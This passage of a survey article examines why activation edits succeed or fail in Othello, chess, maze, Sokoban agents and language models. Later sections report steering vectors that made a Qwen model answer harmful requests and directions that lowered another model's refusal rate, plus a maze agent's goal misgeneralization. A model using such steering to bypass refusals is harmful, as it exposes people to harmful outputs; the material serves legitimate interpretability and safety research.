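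The game with adjacent placement and no flips is harder to interpret. The number of moves determines how many discs each player has, so flipping a single disc always creates an impossible board. These edits fail, possibly because the boards are impossible. Swapping the colors of two discs preserves the counts and sometimes gives a possible board. The inverse map scored +0.88 on swaps that gave possible boards and +0.65 on those that gave impossible ones. On the impossible boards, it also damaged the rest of the prediction so much that the output as a whole was barely better than with no edit.

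Brodjian and colleagues then fitted the inverse map only to activations from the point in the game where they made the edit, rather than from all points. Its score for single flips rose from −0.03 to +0.86. The boards were just as impossible as before, so the editing method had caused the earlier failure. The new map also works at nearby moves by the same player, but it still fails at moves by the other player.

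The same researchers also found that an edit can fail even when the edited world is possible. They trained networks to predict the next frame of a simple world where two discs drift about and an observer sees them as a row of pixels. Moving one disc to another free spot always gives a valid scene. When they edited the activations so that a linear probe gave the new position exactly, the predicted frame hardly changed, and the score was −0.10. The inverse map scored +0.59 in the same network. They suspect that the network works on something closer to the image itself and never computes positions in two dimensions.

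### Edits in the wrong layer

Where a researcher makes the edit also matters, even when the target board is ordinary. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) took two legal moves from the same position in an Othello game. They ran the network on the first move, edited a single layer to encode the board after the second, and compared the output with the network's output when given the second move. Both boards are possible because each follows a legal move, and they can differ in several discs.

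The edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had no effect on the predicted moves, although a linear probe classifies more than 99 percent of tiles correctly there. The network may have already used the board to work out its moves by that stage. The edit also failed in networks with one layer. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of networks trained on several versions of the game, gives a similar explanation for why an edit to the last layer works less well as the game goes on. Such an edit can only relabel the output, not redo the computation that led to it.

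The failures late in the game are harder to explain. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may then rely on surface statistics instead of the board. Nanda and colleagues found some support for this, since in late positions the network often computes the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board. But when they edited late positions at every layer, the average error fell from 1.988 without the edit to 0.112. So the network still uses the board late in the game, and it seems more likely that edits to one layer fail because they are too weak to override whatever else it uses.

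Chess networks show a similar dependence on the layer. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games between human players. After a network produced a move, he deleted the piece being moved by subtracting that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. Without the edit, about 41 percent of the networks' moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, and the illegal moves typically used the missing piece. Editing several layers raised the legal share to 92 percent in the larger network and 90 percent in the smaller one.

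In the smaller network, Karvonen also tried editing each layer on its own. Editing the fifth layer gave 85.5 percent legal moves, while editing the eighth gave 42.5 percent, about the same as no edit. Editing the first gave only 7.7 percent, far worse than no edit, which suggests that the edit disrupted much more than one piece. Even successful deletions could make the probe's readings of other pieces less clear. When Karvonen searched for a suitable steering strength for every move, he reached about 98 percent, so at least some of the remaining failures came from the size of the edit. This result is an upper limit, like that of the search over combinations in Othello, because he picked each strength after seeing whether it worked.

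These results leave open how closely a chess network's moves depend on its internal board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares the direction that most changes a board probe's reading with the direction that most changes the network's next prediction. The two are almost perpendicular, which the paper presents as a sign of a weak causal link. When an attack made a network play an illegal move, the probe was also more likely to be right about the board than the network's move was. Karvonen's best results came from edits to the middle layers, which leave later layers to turn the board into a move, so both sets of findings may be right. These findings show that a probe trained to read a network's board isn't necessarily a good tool for editing its behavior.

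### Legal moves are not a goal

Othello-GPT learned from random moves, so its training did not favor winning. If it predicts legal moves for an edited board, this is evidence that it uses the board, but the edit can't reveal a goal beyond correct prediction. A maze agent has to do more with an edited location, because it must find a route there over many steps, and an impossible state could interfere with any step.

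The chess networks play well enough to beat a weak chess engine, but Karvonen found that they also encode an estimate of how skilled the players are. Subtracting a direction for high skill cut the larger network's win rate from 69.6 to 11.9 percent. In games that started with 20 random moves, adding the direction raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. This is consistent with a network that predicts what players of a certain level would do, and it counts against describing the network as simply trying to win, even when it plays good moves.

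The skill edits also show that editing something other than the board can change how well the network plays without making its play incoherent. Karvonen kept the edits small enough that over 98 percent of moves stayed legal. From the win rate alone, he couldn't have told whether the network was imitating weaker players or could no longer process the position.

### Mazes with one connection too many

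Maze-solving networks have a target to reach, so editing their map of the maze should change their route. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied two such networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Each receives a maze as text and writes out the shortest path from start to target. The text lists every pair of neighboring squares with an open passage between them, with a semicolon after each pair. Stan solved 96.6 percent of mazes and Terry solved 94.3 percent.

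The training mazes had no loops. Some were 5 by 5 grids in which every square could be reached from every other. Such a maze is a tree, so its 25 squares have 24 connections. The grid has 40 pairs of neighboring squares, so walls separate the other 16 pairs. Removing a wall creates a loop, because the two squares already have a route between them, and closing a connection cuts the maze in two. Any single change to one of these mazes therefore gives a maze that the generator would never produce. The other training mazes, on 6 by 6 grids, were only sparsely connected, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly.

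To find out how the networks encode connections, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer and looked for features that indicate whether a particular connection is present. Terry has one such feature for each connection. Stan combines a specific feature with a general one that it shares across connections. To check the method, they replaced the networks' activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, and the paths stayed the same.

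They then switched features on or off, using 200 examples for each connection. "On" meant the highest value they had observed for that feature in a small set of mazes, and "off" meant zero. A missing connection has no semicolon of its own, so they made the change at every semicolon in the maze. The edited state is therefore unusual both because it describes a loop and because it encodes the same extra connection at many semicolons that normally belong to other connections.

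Even so, the networks often used the new passage. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35 percent of cases. Spies and colleagues show a success in Terry, where switching on one feature led the network to plan a route through a wall described in the input. Unlike a legal Othello move, such a route is consistent with a goal, because it still has to lead to the target. But the edit doesn't move the target, so it tests the network's use of the map more than the goal itself.

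Most additions worked less well when Spies and colleagues set every added feature to 10 instead of its observed maximum. For one connection they report, the highest observed value was about 4.7 in Terry and 12 in Stan, so 10 would be more than twice the maximum in the first network and somewhat below it in the second. Using the same value for every feature can therefore be too strong for one and too weak for another.

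Adding connections also worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Another possible explanation is that switching off a feature leaves the names of the two squares in the text, where later layers might still use them. The two codes would then conflict, as in Othello-GPT.

Every removal failed in Stan, but for a different reason. The text already contained the extra connection that the edit was meant to remove, and Stan can't handle mazes with more connections than it saw in training. Stan learned a separate code for each position in the text, and such codes often don't carry over to longer inputs. Terry uses a position encoding that handles longer inputs better.

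Stan's attention pattern suggests how this goes wrong. Each connection takes up four tokens, so 24 connections fill 96 positions. Up to about position 100, certain parts of the first layer attend from a semicolon to the tokens one and three positions back, which are the two squares of the connection that just ended. After that, they attend five and seven positions back, where the squares of the previous connection would be.

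Stan fails on these inputs with or without the edit, so the failed removals give no evidence about whether Stan uses the connection features. Only Terry's results can support the claim that adding works better than removing. The removals also don't test a maze cut in two, because removing the extra connection from a loop leaves an ordinary maze. A divided maze would be a poor test anyway if the start and the target were in different parts, because no path would be correct.

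Stan's results show that whether a world is impossible is a separate question from whether a network can use the state that encodes it. When a researcher types out a maze with one connection too many, every activation comes from a valid input, and Stan fails. When she instead gives Stan a maze of normal length and adds the extra connection by editing a feature, there may be no input that could produce the resulting state, yet Stan plans a correct route about a third of the time. Othello-GPT likewise handled impossible boards about as well as possible ones, while edits toward ordinary boards failed in its last layers. Researchers therefore can't attribute a failed edit to the impossibility of the world it describes unless they also test the same edit where it describes a possible one.

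## Conflicting location codes in a maze-solving agent

The maze networks that Spies and colleagues edited almost always reach their target without edits. The cheese-seeking agent is less reliable. Mini and colleagues ran it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside the training region and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Otherwise it usually heads for the corner, although *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) notes that it gets stuck elsewhere in very rare cases.

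The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in a straight line. A statistical model based on these three distances correctly predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time. If the agent ignores an edit that places cheese far from the corner, it may therefore be treating the edited cheese the same way as real cheese.

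### One activation out of 32,768

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each number from a small patch of the layer before it, so positions in a channel still roughly match places in the maze. The network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture of the maze.

At the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, each channel's 16-by-16 grid covers a maze area of 25 by 25 squares. They moved the cheese and checked all 128 channels. In 11 of them, a patch of high values moved with the cheese. In channel 55, the clearest case they describe, the values are about 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere.

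To redirect the agent, the researchers set one activation in channel 55, at the position that matches the new location, to +5.5. They chose this value, which is about nine times what real cheese produces, by testing a range of values in a single maze. Although they changed only one of 32,768 activations, the agent often walked to the new location instead of to the real cheese.

The edit worked best for targets toward the top right. A reader of the team's forum post asked how often they could send the agent to the other corners of the largest mazes while the cheese stayed in the top right. Mini and colleagues had not counted, but one of them guessed that editing about 11 activations would work about 50 percent of the time for the top-left corner and 14 percent for the bottom-right.

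### How the edit makes the codes disagree

Suppose the cheese is at A and the researcher wants the agent to go to B.

1. The early layers process a picture with cheese at A. All 11 channels now have high values at A.
2. The researcher sets the activation for B in channel 55 to 5.5. The channel now has two peaks, the original 0.6 at A and the new 5.5 at B.
3. The other ten channels still have high values only at A. So do any further channels that encode the cheese's location without anyone having noticed.
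4. The later layers compute a move from this mixture.
5. The agent takes a step. The next picture still has the cheese at A, so the researcher repeats the edit and the same conflict arises again.

Unlike Othello-GPT, the maze network has no route around the edit. Its later layers receive only the 32,768 activations at this point, so the real cheese can influence the move only through those the researcher didn't change.

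Mini and colleagues also overwrote all of channel 55, using a constant negative value everywhere except at B. This removed the old peak from channel 55 but left it in the other ten channels. The agent followed the edit about as well as before and was only slightly less drawn to the real cheese, so the conflict inside channel 55 probably had little effect.

The agent usually walked a sensible route to one place or another, even though channels 55 and 88 pointed to different places. As Mini and colleagues point out, the later layers might have used the cheese's location to work out where the top-right corner is, in which case the conflict could have seriously damaged the agent's ability to find its way. But the edited peak was about nine times as high as the natural one. The agent's walk to B therefore shows that a very strong signal in one channel can outweigh ordinary signals in ten, but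 not what the agent would do if both were of ordinary strength.

### Measurements in mazes without cheese

For their main measurements, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes to reduce variance. They targeted each open square in turn and scored how directly the agent went there:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the agent assigns to the correct move at each step. Taking the nth root puts short and long paths on the same scale. If a ten-step path scores 0.647, the agent has about a 1.3 percent chance of following it exactly, compared with about 2.6 percent at a score of 0.695. The agent's chance of reaching the target is higher, because it can still arrive after pausing or briefly turning back.

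In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 gave an average score of 0.647, and setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, but the paper shows that result as a map of one maze and gives no average, so the size of the gap is unknown.

With the cheese removed, no channel encodes an old location, so neither average measures how the agent handles two conflicting locations, as it must in the demonstrations where it walks past real cheese. Editing only channel 55 still creates a milder mismatch, because that channel has a peak at B while the other ten are in their usual state for a maze with no cheese.

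The scores fell as targets got farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. With edits to seven of the channels, the average dropped from about 0.9 on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. This is probably because the agent tends to head for the corner and responds less to distant cheese. A conflict with real cheese can't be the cause, since there was no real cheese. The edited agent still scored higher than the unedited one at every distance.

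### Taking the channels from another maze

An edit can also create a conflict without oversized values. Across 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the 11 cheese channels with those from a donor maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

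The second figure, 11 percent, measures the edit's side effects, because the codes for the cheese's location agree but the walls differ. Some of this effect may come from information about the walls in the cheese channels, and some from combining activations from two mazes that never occur together. The difference of 29 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the location's effect than the original 40 percent.

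The patch could change the agent's route without making it seek cheese at the new location. When the donor's cheese was in the bottom right, the agent mostly went to the top right. It might have ignored real cheese in the bottom right too, in which case its response to the patch would match its normal behavior.

Mini and colleagues also averaged the change in move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the average change was 1.26 percent when the donor had cheese at a random location and 0.88 percent when it had cheese at the same location. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. As expected, moving the cheese increased the effect only in the cheese channels. But those channels had a larger effect than the others even when the location was the same, either because they carry other information or because the team happened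 to pick influential channels.

### Vectors that work in only one direction

The cheese vector changes every activation in the layer, so it can avoid the conflict between channels. Subtracting it at the starting square of the maze it comes from restores exactly the state without cheese. Once the agent moves, the match is no longer exact, because the vector was computed with the agent at the start. Even so, over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of taking the path to the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. In some mazes the agent behaved just as it did with the cheese removed from the picture, but in others its behavior differed.

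Two further results suggest that the vector hides cheese at a particular place. It works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its position in the original maze. When Mini and colleagues instead added random numbers of similar size, the agent's moves became somewhat incoherent, so disruption alone doesn't explain why the vector makes the agent ignore the cheese but otherwise move coherently.

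Adding the cheese vector has no visible effect on cheese-seeking. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that an agent that already sees the cheese gains nothing from a stronger signal that the cheese is there.

The team found the opposite pattern with a second vector. They altered a maze so that a corridor led to the top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this "top-right vector" makes the agent more likely to go all the way to the corner instead of stopping short, as it often did before. Subtracting it does nothing. Alex Turner, a co-author who presented the vector in a follow-up post in March 2023, wrote that he didn't know why.

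The way the vectors were built may explain both patterns. Adding the top-right vector at the starting square of its own maze gives exactly the activations for the maze with the open corridor. Subtracting it would have to make a closed corridor more closed than a wall already makes it, just as adding the cheese vector would have to make visible cheese more visible. Each vector has an effect only in the direction that leads to a state some real maze produces, not in the direction that leads beyond the original state. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the top-right vector also working in many other mazes.

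It also makes the top-right vector harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues suggest that the agent tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority. But the vector may instead make the later layers respond as if a corridor were open. In that case, it changes the agent's map of the maze, and the agent is drawn more strongly to the corner, as it would be in a maze where that corridor was open.

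Turner tried the vector at several strengths in one maze. At 0.5 it had a minor effect, and at 1 it drew the agent strongly to the corner. The agent still behaved reasonably at 5 and 10, which puzzled Turner, who asked whether the "manifold of usual activations" mattered at all. It evidently mattered at 20, where the agent became much more likely to move down or left from every square, away from the corner. A researcher who had tried only that strength could have concluded that the vector encodes an aversion to the corner.

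Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the agent ignore the cheese and head for the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two edits didn't interfere with each other.

### Missing circuits or an unnatural state

Real cheese attracts the agent more than an edit to all 11 channels does. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they didn't find. If so, their edit would give the later layers only part of the usual signal.

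Some of their other observations fit this. Setting channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking only slightly, while subtracting the cheese vector from the whole layer nearly eliminated it. The location is clearly spread over more than one channel, though the ten other known channels might account for the difference. In the comments on the forum post, the team argued that the channels aren't just copies of one belief about where the cheese is. Channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start separate computations, each encouraging cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. If so, editing one channel would trigger only one of those computations.

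Alternatively, the later layers may handle the edited state less well because it is less natural than a real one. Real cheese produces a pattern of values around its location in each channel, at that channel's normal strength. The edit sets only one value in each channel, and it uses the same value in all 11.

The rise from 0.647 to 0.695 doesn't favor either explanation. Editing 11 channels instead of one changes more of the network's encoding of the location, but it also uses a value of 1.0 instead of 5.5, which is much closer to channel 55's natural value of 0.6.

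An experiment could separate the two by setting the 11 known channels and the other 117 independently. The researcher would record the activations in the same maze with real cheese at B and without cheese, keeping the agent on the same square, and then combine channels from the two runs. Using all 128 channels from the run with cheese would exactly reproduce the agent's normal response to cheese at B, because the later layers have no other input.

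| The 11 known channels | The other 117 channels | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No cheese | Real cheese at B | If the agent goes to B, other channels also carry the location |
| One value of +1.0 at B, set by hand | Real cheese at B | If the agent does worse than with real cheese, the hand-set values are at fault |
| Real cheese at B | No cheese | If the agent does better than with hand-set values, natural values matter |

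The middle combination tests the second explanation most directly, since all the channels place the cheese at B and only the hand-set values are unusual. A failure in the top row would be harder to interpret, because the other channels might not encode the location, or the 11 channels that encode no cheese might override them. Both explanations may be partly right, and the sizes of the differences would then show which matters more.

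### Erasing the old plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues dealt with conflicting codes directly when they edited their Sokoban agent's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To make it take the long one, they erased the old plan by adding the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and wrote a new plan by adding the direction for the desired move to the first square of the long route.

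An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of cases, and edits to a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 percent. Leaving out the "never" part lowered success, especially for the agent's own path. Writing a new plan is evidently less effective while the old one is still in place.

Random vectors of similar size also made the agent take the long path in roughly 30 percent of cases, though the rate varied widely between vectors. So a meaningless edit can produce the intended behavior fairly often, perhaps because it disrupts the short route and leaves the long one as the only alternative. The real edits did far better, but without this comparison a researcher could easily overrate a success rate of 30 or 40 percent.

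Bush and colleagues then varied the strength of the edit and the number of squares they edited on the long route. Success fell when the strength was too low or too high. Editing more squares helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones. They argue that weak edits barely change the plan, while strong ones push the activations outside their usual range, and each additional square pushes them further. This explanation fits the results well, but success rates alone don't show how far the activations moved.

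A study of another Sokoban agent with the same design may explain why weak edits fail. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the agent's channels hold possible routes, which the network extends forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. If Bush and colleagues' agent works the same way, an edited route has to be stronger than the original to survive, and erasing the original makes that easier.

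In such a network, conflicting codes are a normal stage of planning, and the network has learned to resolve them. The maze agent had no such training, because its mazes never had cheese in two places. It is therefore more surprising that the agent handles conflicting locations at all, and there is less reason to expect it to do so reliably.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that an edit can fail because the network isn't using the edited channels at that moment. Edits to the channels for box routes changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3 percent of cases, while edits to the channels for the agent's own path did so in 53.2 percent. The path channels affect the agent's moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

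### Changing which key an agent collects

Another maze agent shows that a large edit can resemble an ordinary change in the network's state. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of them, the agent took the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

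Adding the same number to every activation in one of the later convolutional layers changed which key the agent chose. With a shift of +4.8, it chose the green key 94 percent of the time. Negative shifts made it choose the red key at most 52 percent of the time, at −5.8. The agent could still find its way, but it more often collected nothing when the shifts were extreme.

Activations in this layer are strongly negative over parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects the keys. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. The positive shift of 4.8 may therefore have its effect by making the activations resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. The blue key is still in the picture, so this edit too creates a conflict between the progress the activations indicate and what the agent can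 see.

The negative shift has no such explanation. The same approach also gave different results in an earlier layer, where a shift of +0.30 made the agent choose the red key 75 percent of the time. According to the thesis summary, it is hard to predict which value will lead to which key.

Edits at a single location usually worked only at values well above the 99.9th percentile of what the network normally produces. Setting whole regions to zero, a value within the normal range, worked every time. The agent avoided the regions set to zero and went to the one left unchanged. It still avoided the same regions when the keys switched places. The edit controls which regions the agent avoids, so walking to the green key under this edit is not evidence that the agent was seeking that key.

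## How size and distance affect edits in language models

The success rates in Sokoban don't show how far Bush and colleagues' strongest edits moved the activations. Experiments on language models provide some of the missing evidence. Some measure directly how far an edit moves the activations, and others track how the output changes as an edit gets stronger.

### Measuring the departure

The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two states. Suppose a layer has two activations. An edit sets them to (4, 6), and the corresponding natural state is (1, 2). The differences are 3 and 4, so the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The calculation is the same for a language model, which has thousands of activations per token.

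Earth mover's distance compares two whole groups of states. It treats each group as a pile of earth and gives the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. Suppose one activation has the values 1, 2 and 3 in three natural states and the value 2 in all three edited ones. The edits have erased the variation, but comparing each edited value with its nearest natural neighbor misses this because 2 also occurs naturally. Turning the edited values into the natural ones requires changing one 2 to a 1 and another to a 3, so the earth mover's distance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

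Grant and colleagues applied both measures to three common methods in Llama language models: adding a mean-difference vector, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a version of distributed alignment search. Each edited state had a natural counterpart, the state that a perfect edit would have produced. As a baseline, they measured how far apart groups of natural states are.

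All three methods moved the activations further than this baseline, although such edits often produce the intended behavior with high accuracy. Even the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction exceeded the baseline, though a reconstruction isn't supposed to change anything. A reconstructed state may therefore be unnatural before a researcher edits any of its features, unless she adds the reconstruction error back in.

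Grant and colleagues found a link between distance and failure in small constructed networks, although not every departure from natural states is harmful. Across 30 training runs, edits that lay further from natural states during training were less accurate on new data, and distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy. The runs also differed in how the researchers trained the edits, so distance may not have been the cause.

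Unlike these three methods, some published experiments are designed to exaggerate a value, multiplying a feature by up to 15. Multiplying by 15 adds 14 times the feature's usual contribution, so if that contribution is a vector of length 2, the state moves by 28.

### Too weak to show or too damaged to answer

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, varied the strength of an edit while keeping its direction fixed. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. Then they ran the original model and the copy on the same prompts and averaged the differences in their activations. Adding this average to the original model's activations made it more willing to help with harmful requests unrelated to code.

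The experiment tested five edit strengths on 313 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful and scored its coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as showing the target behavior only if it was harmful and scored above 50 for coherence.

At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one was harmful. The number of coherent harmful answers rose to 27 at strength 2 and 117 at strength 2.5, then fell to 40 at strength 3 and zero at strength 5. Only 63 answers were coherent at strength 3, and only 4 at strength 5. The incoherent outputs included a repeated formatting marker and a nearly empty reply.

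The rate of the target behavior was therefore close to zero at both ends of the range. At strength 1 the edit was too weak to change the model's decision, and at strength 5 the model was too damaged to express a decision. Cao and colleagues warn that the near-zero rate at strength 5 isn't a return to safe behavior. A maze agent that never reaches the edited cheese poses the same problem of interpretation.

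Counting only the coherent answers helps separate the two cases. At strength 3, the target behavior appeared in 13 percent of all answers but in 63 percent of the coherent ones, so the edit still often had its intended effect when the model could respond coherently. However, the 63 requests that still got coherent answers may not be typical of the rest. At strength 5, only 4 answers were coherent, which is too few for a useful percentage.

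As a control, Cao and colleagues built a different vector in the same way from a copy of the model trained on secure code, and added it at strength 3 to layers 22 to 25. All 313 answers were coherent, and none were harmful. This zero is more informative because the model was clearly able to answer, so the absence of harmful answers reflects what the edit does. But the researchers didn't give the two vectors the same length, so the secure-code vector might simply have changed the activations less.

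The same strength can have different effects in different experiments. In the five-strength test, which added vectors at each of the first 16 layers, the insecure-code vectors gave 40 coherent harmful answers at strength 3. When the researchers added them only at layers 22 to 25, the same strength gave 105. The figure of 105 is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison reports 73 for what appear to be the same settings.

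### How an effect can fade without any damage

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) show in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that an edit's effect can rise and then fall as the edit gets stronger, even in a model with no later layers to disrupt. This pattern alone therefore doesn't prove that an edit pushed the network off its manifold. Their simplified model stores a vector for each text it knows and multiplies that vector by a single matrix to get the probabilities of the next token. They assume that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

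In this model, steering with strength α changes the probability p(z) of a token z to

p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

The sum runs over all tokens z′. M(z) measures how strongly z is associated with the target concept. It is the average logarithm of z's probability after texts with the concept, minus the average after texts without it. For example, suppose a researcher steers toward praise and the model has only three possible next words:

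| Strength | "wonderful" (M = 2) | "good" (M = 1) | "table" (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 5.7% | 0.4% |

Strengthening the edit makes a word more likely as long as its M is above the average M of the model's possible next words, weighted by their probability. That average rises with the strength, so "good" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as "wonderful" gains probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost every token's probability rises and then falls in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it. The tokens with the highest M instead keep rising, and those with the lowest keep falling. Experiments on eleven language models support the theory.

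A researcher who measured praise by the word "good" would have seen the effect appear and then vanish, although nothing in the model had broken. Very strong steering would also make this model repeat a few words endlessly, which looks like damage. Some of the repetition that Cao and colleagues saw might have a similar cause, but a real model has many layers after the edit, and these can also malfunction.

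The edit strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the preceding text. A strength that works well for one prompt can be too high for another, and an average over many prompts may hide this difference.

### The validity-decay model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, attribute the loss of coherence to activations leaving the manifold. They first separate "preference", the model's tendency toward the target concept, from "utility", its ability to do the task at all, because a simple success rate mixes the two.

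Xu and colleagues measure a model's preference and utility with a prompt and two prepared answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Suppose the model gives the positive review a probability of 0.03 and the negative one 0.01. Its preference is the ratio of these probabilities, 3 to 1, and its utility is their sum, 0.04. If an edit makes both reviews ten times less likely, preference is still 3 to 1 but utility falls to 0.004. Xu and colleagues put both quantities on a log-odds scale.

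This separation is useful, but the measure of utility is narrow. If an edited model would write a fluent review in different words, both prepared answers become less likely, and the measure shows a loss of ability. The calculation also assumes that an edit has the same effect on the task for both answers.

Their model of what happens as steering gets stronger rests on two assumptions:

1. For inputs the model handles well, the activations at a given layer almost always lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.
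2. The later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from this manifold. Stronger steering moves activations further away on average, and this accounts for most of the loss of ability.

They call the average reliability "validity" and give it the form

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m is the steering strength and m₀ is the strength at which the steered state meets the manifold. L and p control how quickly validity falls. The values of m₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative strengths. With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 1 without steering, 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4.

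Utility is then a constant times D(m), plus another constant. Preference is (am + c) · D(m) + b, where a is the direct effect of steering and b and c are constants. As the strength m increases, am + c grows and D(m) shrinks. In the example, with a = 1 and b = c = 0, preference is 0.8 at strength 1, reaches its peak of 1 at strength 2, and falls back to 0.8 at strength 4. With p = ½, preference would level off instead of falling.

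Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to two language models, using data on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and other concepts. They report the fit as R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average. For steering vectors, the average R² was between 0.96 and 0.99. But the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and the utility curve has eight, so a close fit to smooth data is weak evidence for the explanation behind the curves.

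To test the curves on new data, Xu and colleagues fitted them on training examples and applied them unchanged to test examples. The average R² for preference under steering vectors fell to between 0.53 and 0.88, and in one case R² was −0.14, which is worse than guessing the average. The curves predicted utility much better, with an average R² of at least 0.98 in five of six combinations of model and vector type. They predicted test examples far less well for edits to the model's weights, where one R² was as low as −12.03.

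The formula therefore fits the loss of utility under steering vectors fairly well in these models, and the change in preference less well. The fits don't establish the cause, because they relate behavior to steering strength rather than to a measured distance from natural states. Any other process that worsens smoothly with strength could produce similar curves.

Utility sometimes rose slightly when the researchers steered a little in one direction, and they suggest that the unedited state may not lie exactly on the fitted manifold. But an unedited activation from an ordinary prompt is, by definition, a state the model naturally produces. In those cases, the formula seems to locate the states in which the model does best on the task, which may not be the states it normally produces.

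### Why edits of equal size differ

Both accounts treat an edit as movement along one line, but edits of the same length can have very different effects in different directions. Suppose that changing a steering vector by x in one direction and y in another changes some measure of the output by ½(100x² + y²). A step of 0.1 then changes the measure by 0.5 in the first direction but by only 0.005 in the second.

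In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) look for such differences in real models. They compute how sharply the model's loss curves as the steering vector changes. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen word. They call high-curvature directions "sharp" and low-curvature ones "flat". The flat directions resemble the null space in Grant and colleagues' theory, because later layers barely respond to changes along them.

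Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four kinds of behavior, at three layers each. In every case, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. They took ordinary mean-difference vectors and removed the part that lay along the 15 directions with the highest curvature. This part made up at most about 5 percent of a vector's squared length, so the remaining vector was at least 97 percent as long and pointed almost the same way.

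The small change had a large effect on what the models wrote. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78 percent of harmful requests. A vector that should have strengthened refusal lowered the rate to between 36 and 44 percent, depending on the layer. Removing the sharp part of the vector raised the rate to between 88 and 98 percent. If the researchers had tested only the original vector, they might have concluded that the model has no direction that promotes refusal.

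Their evidence is weaker for the claim that steering along the sharp part alone reverses the intended behavior in all 36 conditions. They base this claim on steering having gone the wrong way on 53 to 100 percent of inputs. They count an input as going the wrong way if the steered model gives an undesired word a higher probability than the desired one, which can happen without any reversal if the model already preferred the undesired word before steering. Random directions also went the wrong way on 60 to 86 percent of inputs in most conditions.

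The sharp directions had almost no overlap with the directions in which natural activations vary most. Two random sets of directions would be expected to overlap about as much. A researcher who judges an edit only by comparing it with natural variation could therefore miss the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

However, a network can be sensitive to an edit without being damaged by it. If a network relies heavily on some fact, changing that fact should have a large effect, and the direction that encodes it may well be sharp. Removing sharp directions from an edit could remove part of what the researcher wants to test. In one of Azizi and colleagues' tests on Llama, removing 25 directions worked less well than removing five. They also estimated the curvature from only 12 prompts at strength 1, while many of their tests used stronger steering.

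### When the examples disagree about the direction

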